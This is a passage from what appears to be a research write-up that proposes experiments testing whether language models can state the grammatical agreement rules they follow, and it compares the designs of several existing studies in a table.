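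Testing the pretraining objection would require a series of rules. The easiest might be "agree with the nearest noun", which linguists have often described. Next would come the exceptions for animals and for "near", and then a rule with no natural description, such as an exception for forty nouns chosen at random. If a model kept choosing the right verbs throughout the series while its statements of the rules got worse, that would suggest that models can put a learned pattern into words only when they already have words for it. Results from the random list would need careful interpretation, though, because a person who had learned the list by ear might also be unable to recite it.

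A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. A model that answered "I use whichever sounds right" might have no access to the rule, or it might have learned from chat training that people answer such questions this way. Treutlein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as well as open ones, and a multiple-choice question here could ask the model to choose between a rule with "near" and a rule with "beside". If the model couldn't choose correctly even though its verbs reliably followed one of the two rules, that would be fairly good evidence that it knows the rule implicitly but can't access it.

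Each of the existing studies has some of the parts.

| Study | Rule learned in training | Rule of a language | Statement compared with the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beguš and colleagues, sound rules | no | yes | no |
| Qiu and colleagues, nonsense commands | no | yes | no |
| Ma and Xu | no | yes | yes, but roughly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | yes | no | no |

Ma and Xu make the closest comparison, and their plural experiment even includes odd exceptions. Treutlein and colleagues' Functions task has the closest training setup and would need few changes. Researchers could replace the pairs of numbers with sentences and score each definition the model states against its actual outputs, especially for the functions it got wrong.
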